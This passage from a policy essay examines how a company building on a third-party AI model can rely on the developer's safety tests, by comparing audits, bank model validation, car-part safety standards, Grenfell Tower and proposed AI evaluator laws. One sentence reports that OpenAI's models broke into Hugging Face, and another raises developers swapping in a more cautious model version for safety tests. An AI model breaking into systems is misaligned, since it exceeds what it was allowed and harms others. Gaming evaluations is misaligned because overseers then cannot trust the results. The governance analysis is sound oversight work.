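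A careless reader of a SOC report can miss that the auditor did not test a subcontractor's controls. A provider that rents its computers from a cloud company can either include the cloud company's controls in the report or exclude them. Auditors call exclusion the carve-out method. The report's description still mentions an excluded subcontractor, but the auditor has not tested its controls, so the customer needs a separate report on it. An integrator that buys a model through a cloud host could have this problem with two reports, one that covers only the host and another that covers only the developer's own service.

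The auditor's report also lists controls that the customer has to operate. An auditor may find that a provider reliably keeps out anyone without a valid account. But the provider can't know when a customer's employee has left, so the customer has to delete the accounts of people who leave. Auditors call this a complementary user entity control, and their opinion on the provider holds only if customers operate such controls properly. A customer that doesn't read the list may be relying on a favourable opinion that doesn't apply to it.

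Changes made after the period ends appear only in the next report. Until then, many providers send a "bridge letter" explaining whether their controls have changed. The provider's management signs the letter, and no auditor checks it.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer SOC 2 reports to business customers. The chemistry company should read its supplier's report, because its students' questions pass through the supplier's computers. But these reports cover matters such as who can read the data, not whether the model will explain how to make a toxic gas. The format would also allow an auditor to test a safety control over a period, for example by checking whether a filter was switched on every day.

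### Vendor models in banks

Banks buy statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and the vendor often keeps the formula secret. In its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to validate these models as they would models they had built themselves. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the answer and enough influence to get the model changed.

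The full guidance attached to SR 11-7 told banks to require vendors to provide evidence about the model's design and intended use, test results, and a clear account of its limitations. It accepted that vendors might withhold the code, in which case a bank should rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output moves and on comparing the model with others. The bank also had to plan for the vendor going out of business or dropping the product. *Validating Vendor Models*, a guide from the consultancy RiskSpan, recommends keeping a second model that can serve as both a check and a backup.

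When a bank couldn't validate a model properly, the Federal Reserve wanted senior managers to know and to compensate. They could make the model's output more cautious, restrict its use or rely on other models.

Banks can manage without the formula because they eventually find out whether the model was right. If a vendor's model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 60 defaults. If 110 borrowers default, that is far more than chance would explain if the loans are independent, and the bank knows that the model is too optimistic for its customers. The chemistry company could use the same method for common failures, such as wrong advice about gloves, but not for help with chemical weapons, because it can't wait for the outcome.

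The US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but applies the same principles to their models. It describes sound practice as understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, having the bank's own staff or outsiders validate the model, and continuing to compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank that customises the model should document and justify the changes.

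The new version is weaker in several ways. It no longer lists what a bank should demand from a vendor, and it doesn't explain what to do if the vendor refuses to share enough for the bank to understand the model. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

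A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's language model therefore has to look elsewhere for guidance. Tyche Consulting points out that the agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party risk still covers models that a bank accesses through a vendor. Under that guidance, if a supplier will not provide information a bank wants, the bank should record the gap, work out the risk it creates and consider ways to reduce it, such as getting the information from another source, adding controls or choosing a different supplier.

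*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, agreed that the old rules did not fit language models but warned against removing them without a replacement. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI.

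In November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is a recent executive order's term for AI in general. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Vendor risk is one of the framework's 16 components.

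According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks but allows a bank to adapt how it validates a model that comes from a third party or changes continuously. On that wording, a bank could test such a model more often because it keeps changing, or less deeply because the vendor discloses so little.

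### Car parts designed for an unknown car

A company that designs a safety chip for steering systems usually wants to sell it to many carmakers, so it can't know which car the chip will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A developer that releases a general-purpose AI model has much the same problem.

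The chip maker has to guess how the chip will be used. It writes down the safety requirements that a typical car would place on the chip and what it expects the rest of the car to do, then designs and tests the chip against those assumptions. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, based on how badly someone could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. At grade D, the strictest, the person who assesses the chip's safety must be independent of the department that developed it, but can work for the same company. Many suppliers also pay an outside firm for a certificate, although the standard doesn't require one.

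The buyer gets a safety manual that lists the supplier's assumptions about the car. It may also see the supplier's analysis of how the chip could fail, often under a confidentiality agreement. It then has to check each assumption against the actual car. Suppose the chip signals its own faults within 10 milliseconds, and the manual assumes that the car can tolerate a fault for 100 milliseconds. In one model of car, the steering becomes dangerous 30 milliseconds after a fault, and the motor needs 25 milliseconds to shut down once it gets the signal. The chip works as the supplier's tests showed, but the car is unsafe because signaling the fault and shutting down the motor can take 35 milliseconds in total.

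Under the standard's guidance, a buyer who finds that an assumption is wrong can show that the difference doesn't matter for safety, change the car's design, or get the chip changed. Here, a motor that shuts down in 15 milliseconds would solve the problem. The same analysis applies if the supplier later alters the chip or the carmaker alters the car. For parts that a supplier develops for a particular customer, the standard also requires an agreement on who does which safety work and what evidence they exchange.

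Assumptions like the 100 milliseconds are conditions of use. The supplier's results remain valid only while the finished product meets them, and the buyer has to make sure it does. The customer's controls in a SOC report are conditions of use too.

System cards seldom state conditions of use, but some of their results depend on them. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had better results on claude.ai, but the site's system prompt was in effect a condition for getting them. A safety manual for the model would give integrators the prompt text they need and state how much worse the results are without it.

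Conditions for an AI model would be harder to write than those for a chip. "Users are trained chemists" is much vaguer than 30 milliseconds, which an engineer can measure, and a developer may not know which features of a product affect its results. Nobody yet knows which parts of DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 so much more likely to give harmful answers. A list of conditions would therefore always be incomplete, and the integrator would still have to test the finished product.

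### Fire tests and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with plastic-cored aluminium panels and put combustible insulation behind them. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, found that the makers of the panels and insulation had been systematically dishonest about their fire tests.

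Arconic made the panels used on Grenfell Tower. Builders could rivet the panels on flat or fold them into box shapes called cassettes, as they did on the tower. In French tests in 2004, the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the flat panels. Arconic did not disclose the cassette result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. The BBA's 2008 certificate covered both forms and indicated that the panels could count as Class 0, the rating that official guidance recommended for the outside of tall buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger from 2005 until after the fire. Arconic denies misleading anyone and says its product was safe and legal to sell.

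Even an honest Class 0 rating would have been poor evidence of how a whole wall would burn, because it describes how a material's surface behaves in small tests. In the larger British test, BS 8414, testers build a section of complete wall several metres high and light a fire at the bottom.

Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed this test in early 2014. It tried again in May with fire-resisting boards hidden in the wall at critical points, and passed. Neither the laboratory's report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The Inquiry also criticised the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, partly for poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour.

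A small part of the insulation came from Kingspan. In 2005, one complete wall containing its K15 insulation did well in the large test. Kingspan then marketed K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, though it knew the result applied only to that particular wall. It had changed the product by the time of further tests in 2007 and 2008, and kept relying on the 2005 result even after those tests went disastrously. Kingspan has acknowledged serious failings, but points out that the fire spread mainly because of the panels, which it didn't make.

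The people who designed and approved the refurbishment had several chances to notice the problem. Celotex's product literature listed the components of the wall that had passed the fire test, including fibre-cement cladding, and left it to the building's designer to consider any changes. The plastic-cored panels at Grenfell plainly did not meet this condition of use. Nobody on the project properly assessed the wall that the builders were going to put up.

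The architects, Studio E, did not understand how dangerous the panels were. The cladding contractor, Harley, gave too little attention to fire safety and relied on others. The fire consultants, Exova, never completed their fire strategy for the refurbished building, and the council's inspectors approved the work without checking it properly. Each firm tended to assume that someone else was responsible for the safety of the materials. They also trusted the BBA, which depended on manufacturers for its fees and much of its information. The Inquiry found that the BBA's procedures were neither wholly independent nor rigorous.

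Most of these errors could happen with AI. A developer could withhold results for the interface its customers use, as Arconic did for cassettes, or keep citing results for an older version, as Kingspan did. An integrator could even make Kingspan's claim in good faith by advertising its assistant as safe because the model inside it passed the developer's tests. The case also shows how conditions of use can fail. Celotex's sentence shifted responsibility to the designer but did not indicate which changes were dangerous, and the designers did not act on it.

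### The arrangements compared

| | Drug master file | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Vendor model in a bank | Safety element out of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier tests | The ingredient's quality and how it makes it | Its own controls, which an auditor then tests again | The model's accuracy | The part, against assumed requirements |
| Who sees the confidential evidence | The FDA, once a customer's application refers to it | An auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays | Often nobody outside the vendor | An independent assessor, who may work for the supplier, and sometimes the buyer |
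| What the buyer receives | A copy of the authorisation letter, and test results for deliveries | The opinion, the tests and any exceptions | Documents and whatever results the vendor will share | A safety manual with the assumptions |
| What the buyer must still do | Confirm the ingredient's identity and validate the supplier's results from time to time | Operate its own controls and get reports on excluded subcontractors | Validate the model for its own use and track outcomes | Check every assumption against the actual car |
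| What happens after a change | The supplier notifies every authorised customer in writing | Customers wait for the next report, with an unaudited letter in between | The bank monitors the model and reconsiders its validation | The companies work out which assumptions the change affects |

Only the drug master file system has a public authority read the secret evidence with a particular product in mind. It would suit facts such as weapons capability, which an integrator can't test and a developer can't safely publish, but companies can't create such an authority by contract. The car standard deals best with the difference between a component and a finished product, and companies can copy it without waiting for a regulator. The bank approach is the easiest to adopt because it needs no cooperation from the supplier, but it works only for failures that happen often enough to measure.

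### What an AI integrator could ask for today

The chemistry company could ask its supplier for a short letter based on the FDA's letter of authorisation. The letter would name the model version, the interface and the sections of the system card that apply to that version and interface. A developer with good records should be able to write this easily, and declining to do so would itself be informative. The company could also ask for the details that American supplement makers get. For a refusal test, these would be the method, the passing score, the number of trials and the number of failures.

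Integrators can also reasonably ask for notice of changes. The contract could require the developer to give advance notice of new weights, as drug suppliers do for a new manufacturing process, and same-day notice of urgent changes to filters.

A larger customer could pay for something like a Type 2 report. An auditor would send test requests through the API throughout the year, check that the filters stayed on and list every exception. Customers could share the cost, as they do with SOC reports. A company that spends $40,000 a year on a model has little chance of getting such a report on its own, so it should at least ask whether the supplier already has one prepared for another customer.

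The most useful thing to ask for is probably a list of conditions of use. For the refusal rates in a system card, it might include these:

- The product uses the named version through the named interface, with the default filters on.
- The system prompt contains the developer's recommended text on self-harm and illegal substances.
- Nobody has trained the model further.
- The model has no documents or tools that the testers' version lacked.

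Developers may be happy to provide such a list because it limits what they promise. The risk for the integrator is that a developer could add a condition that no real product can meet, such as leaving the system prompt exactly as tested, and then blame the integrator for any failure. The integrator should accept only conditions it can check, and ask how far the test results still apply when a product breaks one.

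The chemistry assistant doesn't meet the last condition on the list, because it searches the scientific literature. If the company's own tests show that the search weakens refusals, it can respond much as a carmaker would and limit the search to sources that its chemists have approved. It can't test weapons capability itself, so it has to ask whether the developer's testers had a literature search. If the developer won't answer, the company can follow the banks' example by recording the gap and restricting the search until it finds out.

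## Who can check a developer's tests on the integrator's behalf?

The chemistry company can't make its supplier reveal whether the weapons tests included a literature search, but an outsider with the right access could find out. Government institutes, non-profits and private firms already check some developers' tests, and several lawmakers want to require such checks. The results usually go to the developer or a government, though, so an integrator may learn little even from a thorough check.

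### Testing, auditing and judging

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model on chemical weapons. If a model scores above 60%, the developer will release it only with filters that stop at least 95% of expert attacks. The latest model scores 64%, its filters stop 96% of attacks, and the developer releases it.

An outside tester would measure the model again, and might get 75% by giving it better tools. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer kept its promises, for example by looking for attacks it left out of the 96%. An adequacy assessor would ask whether the promises were good enough. The assessor might well reject the 95% threshold, because if 5% of attacks get past a filter and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

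| Job | What a good result tells the chemistry company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | A second team measured something the company can't measure | Whether the result is good enough |
| Compliance audit | The developer probably did what it said it would | Whether its promises were any good |
| Adequacy assessment | An expert with inside access thinks the safeguards are sufficient | Everyday harms, unless the assessor looked at them |

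A compliance audit on its own can reward low standards, because developers write their own frameworks and those who promise less will pass more easily. An integrator has to read the framework as well as the audit, although a team of two chemists, for example, is unlikely to know whether a weapons threshold is sensible.

### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and signed more in May 2026. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models before release under a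 similar voluntary system.

Both institutes publish some findings, but not always in a form that integrators can use. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for one model that worked on a wide range of dangerous biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the other. The institute didn't name the models, so the chemistry company can't use the comparison to learn which kind it is buying.

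CAISI's findings on Chinese models were more specific, and an integrator could act on them. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests, because anyone can download the model's weights. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, so an integrator would be wise to use the open weights to repeat a few of the tests.

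President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). In it, he asks companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. An earlier draft would have made testing mandatory and allowed 90 days for it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, so reviewers would have reasonable time if developers took part.

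The order is mainly about security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on making AI more secure. An integrator benefits if a reviewer finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release. But the integrator probably won't hear about the flaw, or about a model the developer chose not to submit.

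### Private evaluators and their access

Developers also invite private organisations, such as the non-profit METR, or hire firms such as Trajectory Labs. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but the developer still decides whether METR gets access, how much it sees and when it must finish.

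Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which would let an evaluator state briefly how much it was able to see.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer tells it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the replies, possibly with filters off or on a helpful-only version | Basics such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
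| 2 | Also see word probabilities and some internal activity, and train the model on its own data | Test methods, sample sizes and how well the filters perform | Models with much greater capabilities |
| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluator's result |

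Level 1 access could be enough to check the chemistry company's two biggest unknowns, weapons capability and resistance to attackers. An evaluator would probably need the description of test methods that comes with level 2 to find out whether the developer's own testers had a literature search. Deeper access also makes a reassuring result more convincing. For instance, an evaluator that can train the model further may bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal.

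A lack of time often limits external evaluators more than a lack of information, and more information doesn't help much if they have no time to read it. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and even less with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

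During a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up having tested something quite different from the version that customers receive. The developer could let them rerun a sample of their tests on the final version, which would take much less time than repeating the whole evaluation.

The EU's code of practice normally requires developers of models with systemic risk to use independent evaluators as well as their own testers. A developer can skip this if its model is similarly safe to one already on the market, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and Charnock and colleagues offer their three levels of access as an interpretation. The evaluators' findings go to the AI Office, not to customers. But an integrator could use the code's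 14-day procedure for questions to ask the developer which findings affect the integrator's product.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9925, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, regular adequacy assessments by federally licensed organisations. Illinois has already passed a law requiring a similar compliance audit.

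| | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| How often | Yearly | At least every six months | Yearly, from 2028 |
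| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate against catastrophic risk? | Did it substantially comply with the law? |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | A licensed "independent verification organization" | Any competent third party |
| Conflict rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | The organisation must show its independence from the AI industry and report its funding | Same as for the FRONTIER Act audit |
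| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. Once licensed, it could lose its licence if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

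Suppose a verification organisation reports on 1 March that a developer's chemical filters are too weak. The organisation must send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back the official copy. The developer has until 15 March to explain what it will do, and the organisation then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary a fuller account and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

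The organisation would be entitled to whatever access to unredacted records, systems and staff interviews its work reasonably required. The developer could impose security rules, but the report would have to describe any significant limit on access. That disclosure alone would be an improvement, because readers of today's system cards often can't tell how much an outside evaluator was allowed to see.

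The standard for adequacy is much less satisfactory. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably calculate either the benefits or the risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree. The standard also allows more danger in a more useful model.

The bill's scope could also shrink over time. It uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold, or the ones for revenue and spending, but could not lower any of them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the bill to cover those models.

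### What an integrator would see

The chemistry company could read the summary and redacted copy of each regular report, and it could choose another supplier if a licensed assessor had found the developer's weapons safeguards inadequate. But developers could remove trade secrets, security details and "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might include much of what the company wants to know about the filters. They would have to describe and justify what they removed, as under SB 53. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction they considered too broad, but the company could not.

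News that a favourable finding has been withdrawn between regular reports might take months to reach customers. If a verification organisation decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but the publication duty covers only the regular reports. The company could therefore keep selling its assistant while relying on a withdrawn finding. A drug supplier, by contrast, has to notify every authorised customer of a change in writing.

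The bill would also give verification organisations immunity from claims over losses caused by a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury resulting from their wilful misconduct. One argument for this is that few small firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The immunity wouldn't block claims over the company's ordinary losses, such as the cost of switching models, but the company would still have the same difficulty recovering them as the investors who relied on Arthur Young's audit.

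Like the reports under SB 53, these cover only catastrophic risk, so even an unredacted copy might contain nothing about controlled substances or the wrong gloves.

### Illinois and the rival proposals

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no licensing system or adequacy assessment, but in one respect its audit is more useful to integrators than the yearly federal audit under the FRONTIER Act. The federal audit covers only whether the developer followed its framework. The Illinois auditor has to check compliance with all of the developer's duties under the state law, including the release report and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful auditor would compare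 the published test results with the developer's records.

The federal bill would probably soon end the Illinois audit. It would stop states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting obligations on developers, though states could still regulate companies that deploy AI. Illinois also lets a developer comply instead with an equivalent federal law that the state has approved, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

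The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have gone further on adequacy. It would have required all large developers to hire a licensed organisation to check both compliance and adequacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its ban on state laws would have lasted three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. Virginia considered licensing such organisations itself but only ordered a study.

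Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Prospects for AI bills in general looked poor, since House committees had approved 11 over the summer but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

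Developers and their leaders have proposed their own plans, none of which is law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, override state laws and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the federal law kept the Illinois audit intact, integrators everywhere would get the same redacted reports.

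Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed a federal agency. A standards body could help the chemistry company most by defining a common refusal test, because the company could then compare suppliers. An agency could review confidential results from weapons tests as they apply to a particular product, as the FDA does with drug master files, but it would need a legal duty to give customers an answer.

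Anthropic also confidentially circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. An integrator would therefore have to work out for itself whether an evaluator was competent and independent. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

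### The Gujarat experiment

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave the developer to choose its own checker. Four economists tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Every year, each heavily polluting factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules already limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory.

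Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the board and 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
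- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Technical staff went back to some factories, chosen at random, and measured the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had staff re-measure emissions at factories under the old system, and found that the ordinary audits were dishonest. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the new measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

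Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't their client. Incentives therefore seem to explain much more of the lying than bad character or poor equipment.

When measured after the second year, factories in the new system polluted less than the others by 0.21 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ. Most of this moderate reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board could shut down serious offenders. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

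The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't say how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. A government that copied only one part might get a much smaller benefit.

### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

AI evaluators face a similar temptation. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator work worth $5 million over several years and would go elsewhere after a bad report. If a false report has a 10% chance of discovery, the formula from the sewage example implies that the penalty would have to exceed $45 million to make honesty more profitable. Few evaluation firms could pay that. Random assignment instead reduces the gain from a false report, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator can't take its business elsewhere after a bad one.

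The conflict rules in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act prevent a developer from paying an auditor more for a good result, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's limit on consecutive audits didn't stop false reports, perhaps because a lenient auditor could always find other factories to audit.

Congress could copy most of the Gujarat system with fairly small changes to the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary could assign each developer an evaluator from the pool of licensed organisations. The bill already charges developers fees to cover the cost of registration, and a larger fee could pay the evaluators. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If the Under Secretary did this at random as well as when something looked wrong, evaluators could not predict which of their reports would be checked.

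Repeat checks would work best for test results. A second team could rerun the tests with the same saved weights, prompts and settings, and a large unexplained difference would suggest carelessness or dishonesty. A judgment of adequacy is harder to check because a second assessor may simply disagree. Paying assessors for agreement would be a mistake, since they might write what they expected the next assessor to say. It would make more sense to check whether they looked at all the evidence and reported their reasons accurately.

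There are also far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and a firm that is excellent at testing a model's hacking ability may know nothing about nerve agents. The Under Secretary would have to draw at random within each speciality, sometimes from only two or three organisations. Developers should probably have a limited right to refuse an evaluator on security grounds, with a written reason. Without those limits, they could keep refusing evaluators until they got the one they wanted.

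Even when reports are honest, someone has to act on them. Gujarat's factories responded to a board that could close them, while a voluntary evaluator can at most refuse to endorse a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Integrators could add some commercial pressure by switching suppliers, but only if they saw the reports.

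### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

Latham & Watkins warn that the Illinois requirements will sharply limit the choice of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or not be independent enough. Many people with the right technical knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to.

The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of verification organisations, perhaps too generously. The duty to hire one would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client, so it would never start if nobody qualified. The EU's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator has a similar weakness. But a firm duty gives people a reason to enter the business, and the bill would let licensed organisations subcontract parts of the work to specialists. It would also require a yearly government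 report on the organisations' number, capacity and independence.

The shortage is a good reason to divide the work. Accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports could learn to check whether a developer kept complete logs and followed its release procedure, so that the few people who can judge a chemical weapons test can spend their time on that.

### Can developers share their secrets safely?

An evaluator with deep access could leak a method for getting around filters, or use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also point out that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers also have to spend staff time supervising evaluators.

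For most of these risks, the researchers suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. An evaluator can study a model's internal activity through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some more advanced methods for protecting secrets are still too slow or awkward to use reliably at scale, but the ordinary precautions seem good enough to give evaluators much more access than a few days of sending requests to the model.

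Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding an evaluator's conclusions from customers than for withholding the prompts used in an attack. An integrator could use a summary of which version the evaluator tested, how many expert hours went into the attack and whether it succeeded, even without the prompts that defeated a filter. A developer could share such a summary under a confidentiality agreement, as cloud companies do with SOC 2 reports.

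### Are the methods good enough?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what they should. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. An official licence could give a shaky judgement more authority than it deserves, much as the BBA's certificate did for Arconic's panels.

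Developers release models on the basis of immature tests whether or not an outsider reviews them. An independent assessor can at least point out that a test was too weak to support the developer's conclusion. Compliance audits depend less on how mature the tests are. Even if a weapons test is imperfect, an auditor can discover that a developer ran it five times and published the best score. For now, an integrator should treat a compliance audit's findings as fairly solid evidence, and an assessor's verdict on whether the tests were adequate as an informed opinion.

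### What reaches the chemistry company?

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the checker | What the company could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the British institute | Operating, voluntary | The developer agrees to government testing | Published results that name the model, and summaries in system cards |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | The developer decides whether to take part | Probably nothing directly |
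| Private evaluators | Operating, mostly voluntary | The developer | Published reviews, if they state the version, access and time |
| EU code of practice | In force for developers that sign | The developer | Answers to specific questions |
| Illinois audit | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | A redacted report on compliance, including the accuracy of risk statements |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The developer, from a licensed list for adequacy assessments | Redacted reports on compliance and adequacy |
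| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Not settled | The Illinois reports, if the federal version keeps them |
| Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's agency | Proposals | Not settled | Comparable test results or an official judgement, if the rules provide for them |
| Anthropic's draft | Unpublished until the leak, and under revision | No licensed list | Whatever the evaluator or developer publishes |

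Until the Illinois audits begin, the chemistry company will mostly have to ask its supplier for information. It could request any outside evaluator's report on chemical weapons and jailbreaks, and ask which version the evaluator tested, how much access it had and how many working days it spent. If the supplier refuses to share the report, those three details would still help the company decide how much weight to give the system card's mention of "external testing".

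Lawmakers could much improve the company's position at little cost. They could require developers to give business customers the main findings in confidence, and to tell them within a few days when an assessor withdraws a favourable finding. The company could then switch off the literature search or move to another model while the developer fixed the problem.

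## What would a certificate have to show?

Even an evaluator's unredacted report would be of limited use to the chemistry company, because nobody there is trained to judge it. A certificate would suit the company better, because it is a short, signed statement that customers can act on without reading the evidence behind it. No established scheme seems to issue one for the safety tests of a general-purpose model. The easiest way to decide what a certificate should contain is to go through the ways that relying on test results has failed and ask what information would have prevented each failure.

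### The model and the claim

Kingspan kept citing a fire test after it had changed the product, and a developer could likewise keep citing a safety test after changing the model sold under the same name. The certificate should therefore identify the tested weights by their hash and list the hidden prompts, filters, routing and settings in use during the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers also have a motive to switch versions, since a cautious version may do better in a safety test but sell less well than a more obliging one. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would let outsiders tell versions apart without learning anything about the design.

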